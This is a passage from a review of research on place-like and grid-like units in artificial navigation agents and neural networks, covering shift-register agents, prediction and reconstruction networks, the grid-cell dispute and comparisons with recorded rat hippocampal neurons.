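| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern in the row shows how long ago the feature was active, and after four steps the information is gone. Lin and colleagues' main agent used L = 64 and R = 8, which gives 71 units per feature and 1,136 in total. A trained agent took about 133 steps to reach the goal, so the register covers roughly the second half of a typical journey.

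Two layers of 128 units, which Lin and colleagues call the decoder, turn the contents of the register into an action and a value estimate. The decoder also receives ten depth readings that help the agent avoid walls. Training changes only the decoder, its outputs and the choice of the 16 features. The sparseness, the register and the order in which its units become active are built in, so the agent can't be evidence that learning produces sequences like those of hippocampal cells, though it can show how a learner uses them.

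### Fields that depend on the route

A register unit has no direct information about place. Suppose a feature is active only when the agent passes a particular gap between two walls, and the agent then always moves east at one tile per step. The unit that becomes active three steps later will have a field three tiles east of the gap. If the agent turns south half the time, the same unit will have two weaker fields, one to the east and one to the south. The unit measures the time since the agent passed a landmark, and its activity map looks like a place field only if the agent's routes are regular.

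Units further along the register had broader fields, as one would expect if routes spread out after a landmark. Spatial information was highest in units that became active about 16 steps after the input and lower in later ones. From most starting points, the trained agent went first to the bottom right corner and then to the goal. Lin and colleagues note that late units are informative only if the agent settles on consistent paths like these.

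Regular routes are enough to sharpen the fields in a register with fixed connections, which complicates the comparison with an untrained agent. Spatial information rose in every layer during training, but the routes also became more regular. Learning did change the 16 input features. Their activity maps overlapped less as training went on, so each came to represent different parts of the maze.

The decoder units also had localized fields, although the agent's actions are defined relative to its own body. But Lin and colleagues averaged over headings, and on habitual routes the agent usually faces the same way at a given spot. The decoder units might not have met the stricter criterion that Vijayabaskaran and Cheng used when they found no place-like units in agents with body-based actions.

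### Sparse and dense input

Lin and colleagues replaced the register with other kinds of memory to see how much it contributed. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that learns what to keep and what to discard. Another was a recurrent network with fixed random connections and as many units as the register. They trained each version with the sparse features and again with dense ones, made by removing the normalization and the threshold. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

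| Memory | Sparse input | Dense input | Activity maps reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift register | 0.86 | 0.71 | Sparse input only: localized fields |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.93 | Dense input only: no localized fields |
| Fixed random network | 0.51 | 0.78 | None |

The register did best with sparse input and the LSTM with dense input. Three versions of another fixed memory, which stores a compressed summary of past input, scored between 0.52 and 0.65 with sparse input. All three were as large as the register, so size alone does not explain its advantage. Shortening the register made performance much less stable, and an agent with no sequence at all never became reliable. Lin and colleagues suggest that rare, strong signals are worth storing exactly, whereas an LSTM can build up an estimate of location from many weak ones.

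The dense LSTM agent had no localized fields but navigated at least as well as the sparse register agent, so the task does not require such fields. The two agents differ in both input and memory, so comparing them does not show what produced the fields. The LSTM agent's routes also converged less before the goal, and more varied routes could blur its maps.

Lin and colleagues warn that the register's advantage may not extend to all environments. Learning speeds were similar in five other random mazes, but the register's length mattered less when each action lasted longer, since the same number of steps then covers more ground.

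### Moving the reward and scrambling the units

After training, Lin and colleagues moved the reward to the lower left corner and trained the agent further. It adapted within about 50 million frames, compared with about 350 million for robust performance on the original task. Many fields shifted during this time, which Lin and colleagues call remapping, more so in the register than among the 16 input features.

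In the register, the fields may shift even if the units still respond to the same things. A unit that becomes active 16 steps after a landmark will be active somewhere else once the agent leaves the landmark in a new direction. The reported measure is how far each field's centre moved, not whether it moved towards the new reward. In the mouse experiments on a one-way virtual track, a change of route cannot explain the shift, because the mice passed the same places in the same order before and after the reward moved.

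Lin and colleagues also tested whether the agent relies on units with high spatial information. In the first decoder layer, they shuffled the strengths of the connections from 32 of the 128 units to the next layer. When they chose the 32 units with the least spatial information, the agent still reached the goal every time, in 1,065 frames on average. When they chose the 32 with the most, success fell by 4.9 per cent and the average journey lengthened to 2,794 frames.

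This is good evidence that the second group matters for efficient navigation. It is weaker evidence that spatial tuning is the reason, because of how Lin and colleagues measured spatial information:

I = Σ p_i r_i log2 (r_i / r)

This score is in bits per time step rather than bits per spike, because it is not divided by the average rate r. Doubling a unit's activity everywhere doubles its score without changing the shape of its map. A unit that is almost silent scores close to zero, however sharp its field, so the low-scoring group may consist largely of units that hardly influence anything. A fairer control would shuffle 32 units with the same average activity as the high-scoring group but flatter maps.

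### Reconstructing sensory experience

Networks can develop localized fields without any goal. In *Time Makes Space* (Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues, 2024), a simulated animal wandered at random through rooms one metre square. Each room had its own set of sensory signals, which varied smoothly but irregularly from place to place. A recurrent network received noisy versions of these signals, with up to 20 per cent missing, and learned to reconstruct the complete set. Training also penalized high average activity in the hidden units.

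After training, about 10 per cent of the 1,000 hidden units were active, and about 80 per cent of those scored above 5 bits of spatial information, compared with 0.29 for the input signals. The 5-bit threshold is hard to compare with those used in rat studies. Wang and colleagues describe bins 30 centimetres wide, but a unit active in only one such bin would score about 3.5 bits by the standard formula, so they probably used smaller bins. The input signals are also a weak baseline, since even random connections can produce a place field.

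Wang and colleagues explain the fields by how the network produces its output. Each active unit contributes a fixed pattern of signals, scaled by its activity, and the network adds these patterns together. If a unit became steadily more active towards the east wall, its pattern would increasingly dominate the output there, making the reconstruction wrong at many locations. A unit active in only one region can contribute a pattern that suits that region. Two units whose activity changes steadily across the space are enough to recover a pair of coordinates, but not to reconstruct hundreds of irregular signals. The required output therefore affects whether localized units are useful.

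The fields appeared only when there were more than 100 sensory signals. Strengthening the penalty on activity eventually made every active unit place-like. Wang and colleagues do not consider the penalty a strict sparseness constraint, because it applies to each unit's average activity and not to the number of units active at once.

Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, separated the effect of sparseness more clearly. Their model first extracted features that change slowly as a simulated animal moves and looks around, which produced a distributed, grid-like code for position and orientation. A sparse coding stage then turned that code into localized place fields, head-direction units or units for particular views, depending only on how the simulated animal moved. The slow features already contained the necessary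 information, so sparse coding only had to change its form.

Wang and colleagues also tested how their network represented different rooms. They trained it in 20 rooms, one after another, and repeated the cycle 30 times. Between the second and third cycles, activity patterns had an average correlation of 0.71 for the same room and 0.16 for different rooms, a gap close to one found in rats. But each room had independently generated signals, so a network without any memory could also have produced unrelated maps. More interestingly, the old fields returned faster as training progressed. Early in training, they came back slowly when the animal re-entered a familiar room, with an initial correlation of 0.35. By the thirtieth cycle, the initial correlation was 0.92.

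The recurrent connections changed much more than the input connections when the network moved between its first two rooms. Wang and colleagues therefore predict that fields would still form without recurrent connections but would not return. If that is right, the network's memory helps preserve fields but does not make them localized.

### Predicting the next view

Learning to predict the next sensory input requires no reward, like the method in *Slowness and Sparseness*. *A model of egocentric to allocentric understanding in mammalian brains* describes a network that learned to predict its views from its own movements. It had three recurrent modules, one of which received no movement signals, and a store of visual memories that occasionally corrected the modules' errors. The network developed units resembling place cells, head-direction cells and several kinds of boundary cell. A reinforcement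 learning agent that used the network adapted quickly to unfamiliar environments.

The faster adaptation might depend on the spatial units or on other information in the network. To find out which, one of eLife's reviewers proposed replacing the network's output with artificial signals that have the same spatial tuning but no other information, and testing whether the agent does as well. Another reviewer questioned the network's resemblance to the brain. Its modules learn in parallel, so removing the head-direction units should leave the boundary units intact, whereas in animals head-direction, boundary and place cells rotate together. The reviewer added that an animal's boundary cells respond as soon as it enters a new room, while the network needed training on a range of room shapes.

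The network in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* also predicts the next observation from a partly masked current one and the agent's turns and speed. Only half of its 2,048 units receive these inputs directly. One trained network had 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones. Across ten networks with different random starts, the number of place-like units varied much less (mean 299, standard deviation 5) than the number of grid-like units (mean 30, standard deviation 19).

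Place-like units also appeared earlier in training and under nearly all of 1,000 combinations of noise, masking and memory decay. The grid-like units were more fragile. In the brain, a neuron's outgoing connections are generally either all excitatory or all inhibitory, and the network followed the same rule. Without this rule, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. Allowing each unit to learn a constant offset eliminated the grid-like units but not the place-like ones.

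The paper attributes place-like units to filling in masked signals, and grid-like units to working out how the signals change with movement. In support of this account, heavier masking produced place-like units even among units without direct input, while grid-like patterns failed to form. The place-like units may therefore result more from reconstruction than from prediction, even though the network was trained to predict.

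### Decoding position through field centres

The fixed position decoder in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* strongly favoured localized units. The network received its velocity and a signal identifying the room. The decoder's formula assigned each output unit a centre, the average of all the locations visited, weighted by the unit's activity there. The estimated position was then the average of the centres, weighted by the units' current activity:

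x̂ = Σ p_i μ_i / Σ p_i

Here p_i is the activity of unit i and μ_i is its centre. If a unit centred 2 metres from the west wall has an activity of 3 and one centred at 6 metres has an activity of 1, the estimate is (3 × 2 + 1 × 6) / 4 = 3 metres. A unit that is active everywhere has its centre near the middle of the room and pulls every estimate towards it. To reduce its error, the network has to make units active mostly near their own centres. Training with this formula is a less direct way to produce localized fields than training a network to reproduce the activity of place cells, but the choice of formula still accounts for much of the result.

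This network's training objective penalized activity in the recurrent layer, but the units there became active along the room's boundaries. The place-like units were in the output layer, where the decoding formula applied. Encouraging sparseness by penalizing activity can therefore produce spatial units other than place-like ones, depending on what the next layer has to compute.

The output units also remapped. When the network moved from a square room to one with a central wall, the units' maps in the two rooms were no more alike than randomly paired maps. When it returned to the first room, the original fields came back. No connections changed during this test, so the remapping did not require new learning, unlike the shifts in Lin and colleagues' agent. But the network had trained in both rooms, and the signal identifying the room largely determined which set of fields appeared. The model,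 which had no sensory input to detect the wall, did not reproduce the second field that some place cells develop when an experimenter adds a wall to a familiar room.

### Adding reward to prediction

In *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, Jude and Hennig (2020) trained one network first on prediction and then on prediction and reward together. The agent ran up the stem of a T-shaped maze, turned left or right and returned to the start along an outer arm. Its LSTM had 380 units and received the colours of the surrounding walls, plus a tone halfway up the stem that indicated which arm would contain the reward. During the first stage, the agent followed set routes and learned only to predict the next wall colours.

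Most units had a clear field after this stage, before the agent had received any reward. Jude and Hennig defined a field as a connected stretch of the route where activity exceeded 30 per cent of the unit's peak. Many units were also active outside their fields, especially where the agent heard the tone or had to choose an arm. An LSTM can therefore develop localized units, so its architecture alone can't explain why Lin and colleagues found none in theirs. The comparison is imperfect because the agent always passed the same places in the same order on the narrow track, so a unit that counted steps since the start would also have had a field.

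During reward training, the fields of 50 units (13 per cent) moved forward along the route and ended at reward sites. Jude and Hennig suggest that estimates of future reward, which spread backwards from the goal as the network learns, may have caused this. They did not report how many fields moved in a network that continued to learn prediction alone for equally long, so it is unclear how much of the movement is due to reward.

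After training, 163 of the 380 units had fields at the start of the maze, and 59.5 per cent of these were active there for only one of the two arms. These arm-specific units more likely indicate which arm the agent has just come from as it completes a lap than which arm it will enter next. The rewarded side is random on each lap and the agent hears the tone only after leaving the start, so the network has no information at the start about where the agent will go. Jude and Hennig, however, compare the units to place cells that signal an animal's destination.

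Jude and Hennig also stopped the agent at the top of the stem and decoded position from the network's activity. When the network had trained on both prediction and reward, the decoded position kept moving, first down the arm indicated by the tone, then down the other. Rats' place cells show similar sweeps when the animals pause at a choice. After training on prediction alone, the decoded position moved down only the indicated arm. When the network trained on the reward task without continuing to predict, the decoded position did not move forward at all. The sweeps down both arms depended on combining the two objectives, but the localized fields did not.

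### Separating the possible causes

Reward is the easiest of the four to rule out as a requirement, since most of these networks never received any. It may still influence where fields lie, either directly or by changing the agent's routes. Memory is not required either, since the vision networks of Luo and colleagues and the image-based agents of Vijayabaskaran and Cheng had place-like units without it. It probably matters more in a maze where many spots look alike.

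Prediction and reconstruction both produce localized units, but the simulated worlds also contribute to this result. Wang and colleagues and the 2026 model of grid and place fields both used simulated signals that were similar at neighbouring places. Such signals can produce localized fields even in an untrained network.

The evidence for sparseness is stronger, mainly because Franzius and colleagues could see what the sparse stage added. But sparseness does not explain every case. In the position-decoding network, the units with a penalty on their activity came to represent boundaries, and Jude and Hennig describe no such penalty in their LSTM. Localized units may develop when they make the next layer's calculation easy, and sparseness is one common way to encourage them.

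Lin and colleagues have already trained agents that could be used to separate the effects of sparse input and memory. They would also need activity maps from the LSTM with sparse input and the register with dense input, and all four networks would have to replay the same journeys. Localized units in the LSTM with sparse input would suggest that the input causes localization, while localized units in the register with dense input would suggest that the sequence does.

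## Agents whose designers supplied the place fields

Lin and colleagues built much of their agent's simplified hippocampus by hand, but its place fields still had to emerge. Other designers specify the place fields directly, either as an output that a network must learn to produce or as an input that the agent receives. The place fields in such a model are therefore not a discovery, but researchers can use them to study what happens in the rest of the model.

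### Place-cell activity as a training target

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a recurrent network to keep track of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres across. The network knew where the rat started and then received only its speed and turning. At every step it had to output the activity of 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells. The simulator calculated the correct activity of place cell i from the rat's true position x:

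c_i = exp(−|x − μ_i|² / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−|x − μ_j|² / 2σ²)

Here μ_i is the centre of the cell's field, which the simulator set at random before training, and σ sets the field's width. The sum runs over all the place cells, so their activities add to 1. Banino and colleagues list a σ of 1 centimetre. If the nearest centre is 5 centimetres from the rat and the next is 6, the nearest cell gets 99.6 per cent of the activity. In effect, each cell is fully active wherever its centre is the nearest one and silent elsewhere.

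Training penalized the network for every departure from the values its designers supplied, so the place fields in its output show only that the training worked. After 15 seconds of movement, the position decoded from the output was wrong by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 centimetres for an untrained network.

In the layer just before the output, 129 of the 512 units (25.2 per cent) resembled grid cells, whose firing fields form a repeating hexagonal pattern. Banino and colleagues correlated each unit's activity map with shifted copies of itself, which for a grid produces a new map with a central peak surrounded by six others. Rotating this new map by 60 or 120 degrees leaves it unchanged if the grid is perfect, while rotating it by 30, 90 or 150 degrees does not. The gridness score is the lowest correlation between the map and its rotated copies at 60 and 120 degrees, minus the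 highest at 30, 90 and 150 degrees. For example, correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 at the first two angles and −0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 at the other three give a score of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Units scoring above 0.37 counted as grid-like, a threshold based on maps with the same fields in shuffled positions.

The same layer had units resembling head-direction cells (10.2 per cent), border cells (8.7 per cent) and a few place cells. Because this layer feeds the place-cell outputs directly, its place-like units are hardly more surprising than the outputs, much like the units next to the quadrant answer in Liu and Borisyuk's water maze. But the designers had not specified a grid, and an average of 23 per cent of units were grid-like across 100 retrained networks. None of these units appeared without regularization, mainly 50 per cent dropout.

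### An agent with a stored code for the goal

Banino and colleagues then built the network into a reinforcement-learning agent with a first-person view. A vision network learned to estimate place-cell and head-direction activity from the images, and the simulator again supplied the correct answers for training. The position-tracking network received these estimates only 5 per cent of the time, like occasional glimpses of a landmark. A second recurrent network chose the actions and estimated value. It received the current activity of the layer with the grid-like units, along with that layer's activity from when the agent last reached the goal.

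This stored copy, the goal code, changes whenever the agent finds a goal in a new place. Its units track the goal by design, so they are not evidence that an agent develops such units on its own.

The goal was in a new place in every episode. The agent had to find it once by exploring, then return from random starting points as often as possible. Each arrival was worth 10 points, so the score of 289 in the table means about 29 arrivals in 90 seconds.

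| Environment | Agent with grid-like units | Agent given place-cell activity | Agent with neither | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square arena, hidden goal | 289 | 238 | 112 | |
| Several rooms, visible goal | 347 | 259 | 137 | 261 |
| Several rooms with changing doors | 284 | 91 | 49 | 241 |
| Larger maze with doors, longer episodes | 367 | 176 | 219 | |
| Five-corridor shortcut maze | 124 | 61 | 60 | |

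The comparison with the place-cell agent is more useful than the one with the human expert, who had only ten practice episodes in each environment. Although the place-cell agent received the true activity of the simulated place cells, it did worse than the grid-cell agent, which had to work out its position from noisy movement signals and glimpses of its surroundings. Banino and colleagues had also tried several field widths and used the best one, and they report in their supplement that place-cell agents with fields of mixed sizes did even worse.

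They explain the gap by what an agent can learn from each code about the route between two places. With narrow place fields, two places a metre apart share no active cells, so comparing the activity at each does not show how far apart they are or in which direction. Comparing grid-cell activity can show both. Suppose a track has numbered positions, and one group of grid cells repeats its activity every 3 positions and another every 4, so each group signals only a remainder. Going from position 2 to position 7 advances the remainders by 2 and 1, wrapping round where necessary, and so does going from 4 to 9. No other move from five steps back to six steps forward gives the same pair, so an agent that has learned what the pair means can use it anywhere on the track.

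The goal code guides the agent. When Banino and colleagues replaced it with activity from a random location, the agent went straight to that location and circled it, as rats do when an experimenter removes the platform from a water maze. An agent trained without the goal code scored 123 in the square arena, close to the score of the agent with neither kind of code.

It is less clear whether the grid-like units matter more than the other units. To make an agent that would tolerate damage, Banino and colleagues trained it with a random fifth of its goal code silenced at a time. They then silenced a quarter of the code. The agent scored 126.1 without the most grid-like units, 152.5 without randomly chosen units, and 151.7 without units that had a similar number of fields in irregular positions. The difference is real, but it amounts to fewer than three arrivals per episode. A decoder's estimates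 of the distance to the goal also correlated less well with the true distance after the grid-like units were silenced (0.38) than after random silencing (0.45).

The shortcut mazes tested whether the agent could leave a familiar route. In one, five parallel corridors led towards the goal, but only the last was open. After the agent first reached the goal, all five opened, and the agent with grid-like units mostly took the more direct ones. In another, the shortest corridor had stayed closed at both ends throughout training, so the agent had never seen inside. When it opened, the agent with grid-like units used it, while the place-cell agent kept to the longer route. Crossing unvisited space is an ability associated with a cognitive map, and supplying place-cell activity directly was not enough to produce it here.

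### The dispute over the grid-like units

Banino and colleagues concluded that grid-like units emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate", or track its position from its own movement. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, training methods and position targets. It counted a network as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit had a gridness above 0.8. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few passed this lenient test.

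Whether grids appeared depended on the form in which the network had to output position. Networks that output coordinates or a distance and angle did not develop grids. Neither did networks whose targets were ordinary bell-shaped place fields, at least in the standard architecture. Grids appeared when the target fields had a positive centre and a negative surround, which designers make by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one. The table gives the activity of three possible targets, with a narrow bump of width 12 centimetres and a wide one of 24.

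| Distance from the field's centre (cm) | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bump | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Narrow minus wide, equal heights | 0 | −0.28 | −0.47 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
| Narrow minus wide, narrow four times as tall | 3 | 1.54 | −0.07 | −0.28 | −0.13 |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that several papers describe bumps of equal height, but the papers' code rescales each bump so that its activity sums to the same total across all the place cells. The wide bump covers four times the area, so rescaling makes it about a quarter as tall, as in the last row. Networks trained on equal-height bumps did not develop grids.

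*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) had already offered a mathematical explanation of why the shape matters. The hidden units have to reproduce all the target fields by combining a limited set of patterns. When the targets are single bumps, the most useful patterns vary slowly across the whole arena. In the rescaled version, the positive and negative parts cancel, so slowly varying patterns contribute almost nothing and those of one intermediate wavelength become the most useful. Three sets of stripes with that wavelength, crossing at 60 degrees, form a hexagonal grid. In the theory, a hexagonal pattern works better than a square one when activity cannot be negative.

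This also explains why the width of the target fields determined the grid spacing in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. Almost every network developed a single spacing, whereas an animal has several groups of grid cells, with spacings that differ by a factor of about 1.4 from one group to the next. Even with the favourable shape, modest changes in width could make the grids disappear. When the team gave each target cell several fields of varying sizes, as in real place cells, the networks tracked position as well as before but developed no grids.

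Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that these results fit their theory, because grids emerge robustly where it predicts them and not elsewhere. They were defending a broader claim than one about Banino's network. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the Sorscher group had itself argued that the hexagonal patterns in that network were indistinguishable from smoothed noise.

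Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered the reply with further experiments in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. One disagreement was about how sensitive the grids are to field width. The reply had shown robust grids for widths from 11 to 13 centimetres in networks of 4,096 units. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their own wider sweep, from 8 to 20 centimetres, at that network size and again found that the grids depended strongly on width.

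The other disagreement was about single-bump targets, which are easier to justify biologically. The Sorscher group had released code that produced square lattices from such targets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more complex network, similar to Banino's. When they lowered the dropout or changed the learning rate or optimizer, the lattices vanished, though the network still tracked position accurately. In the simpler networks, single bumps of every width from 5 to 50 centimetres gave no more grid-like tuning than smoothed noise.

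Some results also count against the theory within the range that should favour it. In the 2022 experiments, only one of 1,086 networks trained on general narrow-minus-wide targets did better than the rescaled version, and two networks with identical settings but different random starts did badly. In the later experiments, forbidding negative activity increased square patterns as well as hexagonal ones.

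The two groups now seem to agree that the targets matter. They still disagree about how wide the range of suitable targets is, how well the theory predicts individual networks, and whether path integration can fairly be said to produce the grids. On the last point, Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger case. Thousands of networks tracked position without developing grids, and the Sorscher group's own 2019 work included networks that developed grids from the same targets without a movement signal. Yet in the highlights of its later article, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, the Sorscher group still says that networks trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells, without mentioning the targets.

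Real place cells could serve as the targets in this theory only if each cell had a centre and surround, and the population represented every part of the arena in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, checked both assumptions against recordings of place cells and concluded that neither is likely to hold. Place fields that cluster near goals, for example, violate the second assumption.

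### Place fields that change with reward

In other models the place fields are an input, and learning can change them. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, in *A Model of Place Field Reorganization During Reward Maximization*, gave an agent its true position on a track through a row of bell-shaped fields:

φ_i(x) = α_i² exp(−(x − λ_i)² / 2σ_i²)

The height of field i depends on α_i, its centre is λ_i and its width is σ_i. One set of connections from the fields estimates the value of the current location, and another determines whether the agent moves left or right. The track runs from −1 to 1, with the start at −0.75 and the reward at 0.5.

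The agent learns from its reward-prediction error, the difference between what it expected and what it finds one step later:

δ = r + γ v(next location) − v(current location)

Here r is the reward on this step, v is the value estimate and γ is the discount, which is 0.9. If the agent estimates a value of 0.5 where it is and 0.7 where it arrives, with no reward on the way, the error is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13. The result is better than expected, so learning raises the first estimate and makes the same move more likely. Kumar and colleagues use the same error to adjust the height, centre and width of every field, 100 times more slowly than the connections.

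Fields near the reward quickly grew stronger, and those on either side moved towards it. Later, a smaller peak in density developed at the start. Kumar and colleagues compare this with the recordings of Gauthier and Tank and others, in which fields gather near rewards. The match is loose because Kumar and colleagues measure density as the average activity at a location, which rises when fields grow stronger even if none of them moves. The animal studies mostly counted fields.

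Early in training the agent spent most of its time near the start, yet activity was already concentrating at the reward, so time spent at the reward did not cause the concentration. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues trained an agent whose fields learned the successor representation, the forecast of future visits. Throughout training, that agent's fields followed the time it spent in each place. The two agents had similar fields by the end of training, so an experiment could tell the two accounts apart only by recording from the first trials onwards.

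In both agents the fields also widened and shifted against the direction of travel, as place fields do when rats run repeatedly along a track. This match is closer, since nothing in the design favoured one direction. A third resemblance, to the slow drift of place fields in animals whose behaviour is stable, is weaker. Kumar and colleagues produced the drift by adding random noise to the model's fields, which otherwise hardly changed after learning. The agent could still perform well while its fields drifted, up to a certain amount of noise.

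The model also predicts that a more valuable goal should have stronger fields. In an approximation that fits the simulations well, the growth in a field's α is proportional to the square of the strength of its connection to the value estimate. The prediction is doubtful, since Duvelle and colleagues found no consistent change in place cells when a goal became more valuable. Their result is not decisive, because the model's fields adapt slowly and might not respond to a brief change in value.

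### What each adjustment contributes

Each field has only three adjustable properties (centre, width and height), so Kumar and colleagues could fix some and let the agents learn the others. With 16 fields, agents that could not change their fields levelled off at a discounted reward of about 33 per trial, and agents that could adjust all three properties received the most reward. Adjusting the widths helped most, followed by the heights. Adjusting the centres did not help significantly, and agents that could adjust both centres and heights did worse than those that could adjust only heights.

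In this model, the movement of fields towards the reward contributes least to learning, although it looks the most like a purposeful reorganization of all the changes. Wider fields probably help because each lets the agent apply what it learns at one spot to a longer stretch of track.

All these benefits shrank as the number of fields grew. An agent with eight fully adjustable fields learned about as fast as one with 128 fixed fields, so adjusting fields mainly helps agents that have few of them. The hippocampus has far more, but Kumar and colleagues point out that only about 80 to 150 of the thousands of recorded cells reorganize around rewards, and suggest that the brain may adjust only a small number of fields.

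The reward also moved every 50,000 trials, through a sequence of five targets. Without noise, agents with 128 fields learned the first two targets well but struggled with the later ones. Moderate noise in the fields improved learning of the later targets, but too much made it worse. Drift might therefore help an animal stay adaptable, though testing this would require speeding up or slowing down drift in a living hippocampus.

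Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their learning rule is not biologically realistic, that real place cells often have several fields of different sizes, and that they worked mostly on a one-dimensional track. A 2026 model for robot navigation is designed with place fields of several sizes.

### The use of supplied fields

Several of the seven tests are pointless for fields like these. Kumar's formula depends only on position, so every field is compact and independent of heading from the start, and an untrained agent passes these tests as easily as a trained one. The simulator also does the hard part, which is determining the agent's location. The same applies to Banino's network during training, when the simulator computed the correct place-cell activity for every step.

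Supplying the place fields gives the designer control that learned networks rarely allow. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng could add noise to their agents' learned place-like units, but they could not widen every field without changing the rest of the network. Kumar and colleagues could fix the widths, and Banino and colleagues could replace one spatial code with another and compare how well agents navigated. Such experiments show how a place code helps an agent, or how reward might reshape it, given that the code already exists.

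Results from agents that were given place fields cannot show that an agent would develop a place code by itself. That test requires an agent with no place fields in its input or its training target. Some of the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained to output plain coordinates come close, because they tracked position accurately and nothing in their targets resembled a place field. The team scored these networks' hidden units for gridness. Scoring the same units for compact fields, and comparing them with units in untrained copies run on the same paths, would show whether tracking position is enough to produce place-like units.

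## Agents compared with recorded neurons

Most comparisons so far have relied on published descriptions of place cells, often from tasks quite different from the agent's. A more direct method is to give agents and animals the same kind of task and compare the activity of the agents' units with that of the animals' neurons. Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, using recordings of 612 CA1 neurons from five rats.

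### Two rules in one maze

The rats ran in a plus-shaped maze with one arm blocked on each trial, leaving a T. They started in the north or the south and chose between the other two arms. Under the allocentric rule, the reward was in the same place wherever the rat started. Under the egocentric rule, the same turn led to the reward from either start. The rules alternated in blocks. The rats learned both, but had to find out by trial and error which one applied.

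The agents moved through a grid version of the maze. The table shows the correct turn in each case.

| Rule | Starting in the south | Starting in the north |
|---|---|---|
| Same place | Right | Left |
| Same turn | Right | Right |

An agent that always turns right is correct in three of the four cases. To do better, it has to choose its turn based on where it started, which it can tell only from two cues near each starting point. With the restricted view, the agent sees at most a 3 by 3 patch of squares and nothing behind it, so the cues are out of sight by the time it reaches the junction. With the full view, it always sees all 81 squares.

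The agents were deep Q-networks with layers named after parts of the hippocampus. A "CA3" layer of 50 units fed a "CA1" layer, which fed the value estimates for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The CA3 layer had memory in the recurrent agent but not in the feedforward agent.

With the restricted view, only the recurrent agent learned both rules. The feedforward agent always turned right, so it learned the same-turn rule and performed at chance under the same-place rule. With the full view, both agents learned both rules.

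This part of the result follows almost directly from the design, because an agent without memory cannot use a cue it no longer sees. It is less certain that the rats needed memory for the same reason. Their cues were on the surrounding walls, and the maze's own walls were only 5 centimetres high, so a rat at the junction may still have seen some of the cues. Pedamonti and colleagues reply that rats have poor eyesight and do not look at the cues continuously.

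### Separating strategy, time and decision

Pedamonti and colleagues compared the agents with the rats using demixed principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of neurons that vary most, whatever the cause. The demixed version first averages each neuron's activity at each moment for every type of trial. It then splits these averages into a part that depends only on time, a part that depends on the rule and starting point (strategy), a part that depends on whether the choice was correct (decision), and a remainder that depends on particular combinations (interaction). Finally, it finds the weighted sums of neurons that best reproduce each part.

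The labels can be misleading. Suppose a unit is active only in the east arm, where the same-place rule puts the reward. The table gives its activity at the end of each type of trial.

| Choice | Same place, south | Same place, north | Same turn, south | Same turn, north | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

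The four columns have the same average, so none of the unit's variance counts as strategy. But correct choices usually end in the east arm, so a quarter of the variance counts as decision and the other three quarters as interaction. The analysis therefore finds a decision signal in a unit that responds only to location. Pedamonti and colleagues acknowledge that the rats' decision signal might likewise reflect different paths on correct and wrong trials.

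### How well the agents matched the rats

Strategy accounted for 37 per cent of the variance in the rats' neurons and 27 per cent in the recurrent agent with a restricted view. Interactions accounted for 17 per cent in the rats, 13 per cent in the recurrent agent and 37 per cent in the feedforward agent. The feedforward agent's figure may largely reflect its mistakes. It made most of them under one rule from one starting point, so its wrong choices overlapped almost entirely with that combination.

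Pedamonti and colleagues also compared how each component changed over time, from two seconds before the rat or agent reached the end of the arm to four seconds after. They rescaled each curve by its minimum and maximum, then averaged the squared differences between rat and agent curves, so the error depends on the curves' shapes and not their sizes. The recurrent agent with a restricted view was closer to the rats than the feedforward agent or a recurrent agent with a full view for the strategy and time components. Neither comparison showed a difference for the decision component.

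The full-view comparison is the more informative of the two because the full-view agents had learned both rules and still matched the strategy and time components poorly. An agent that never learned one of the rules has less reason to represent the difference between them. The behavioural results were mixed. The full-view recurrent agent was slightly better at matching how long rats spent at each point in the maze. But removing the cues made rats and the restricted-view recurrent agent perform worse only under the same-place rule, while the full-view agents did worse under both rules.

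Every agent still differed from the rats after the reward point. Activity on correct and wrong trials stayed distinct in the rats but not in the agents. Pedamonti and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent receives its reward instantly, while a rat takes several seconds to eat.

### The help built into the agents

The agents received a top-down map as input, cropped for the restricted view. The map stood in for the spatial information that the entorhinal cortex supplies to the hippocampus, so the agents did not have to work out the layout from first-person views.

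The agents also had a separate set of outputs for each rule, and the experimenters switched between these sets. So unlike the rats, the agents never had to infer the rule. With a single set of outputs, they could learn both rules only if the input included a label for the current one.

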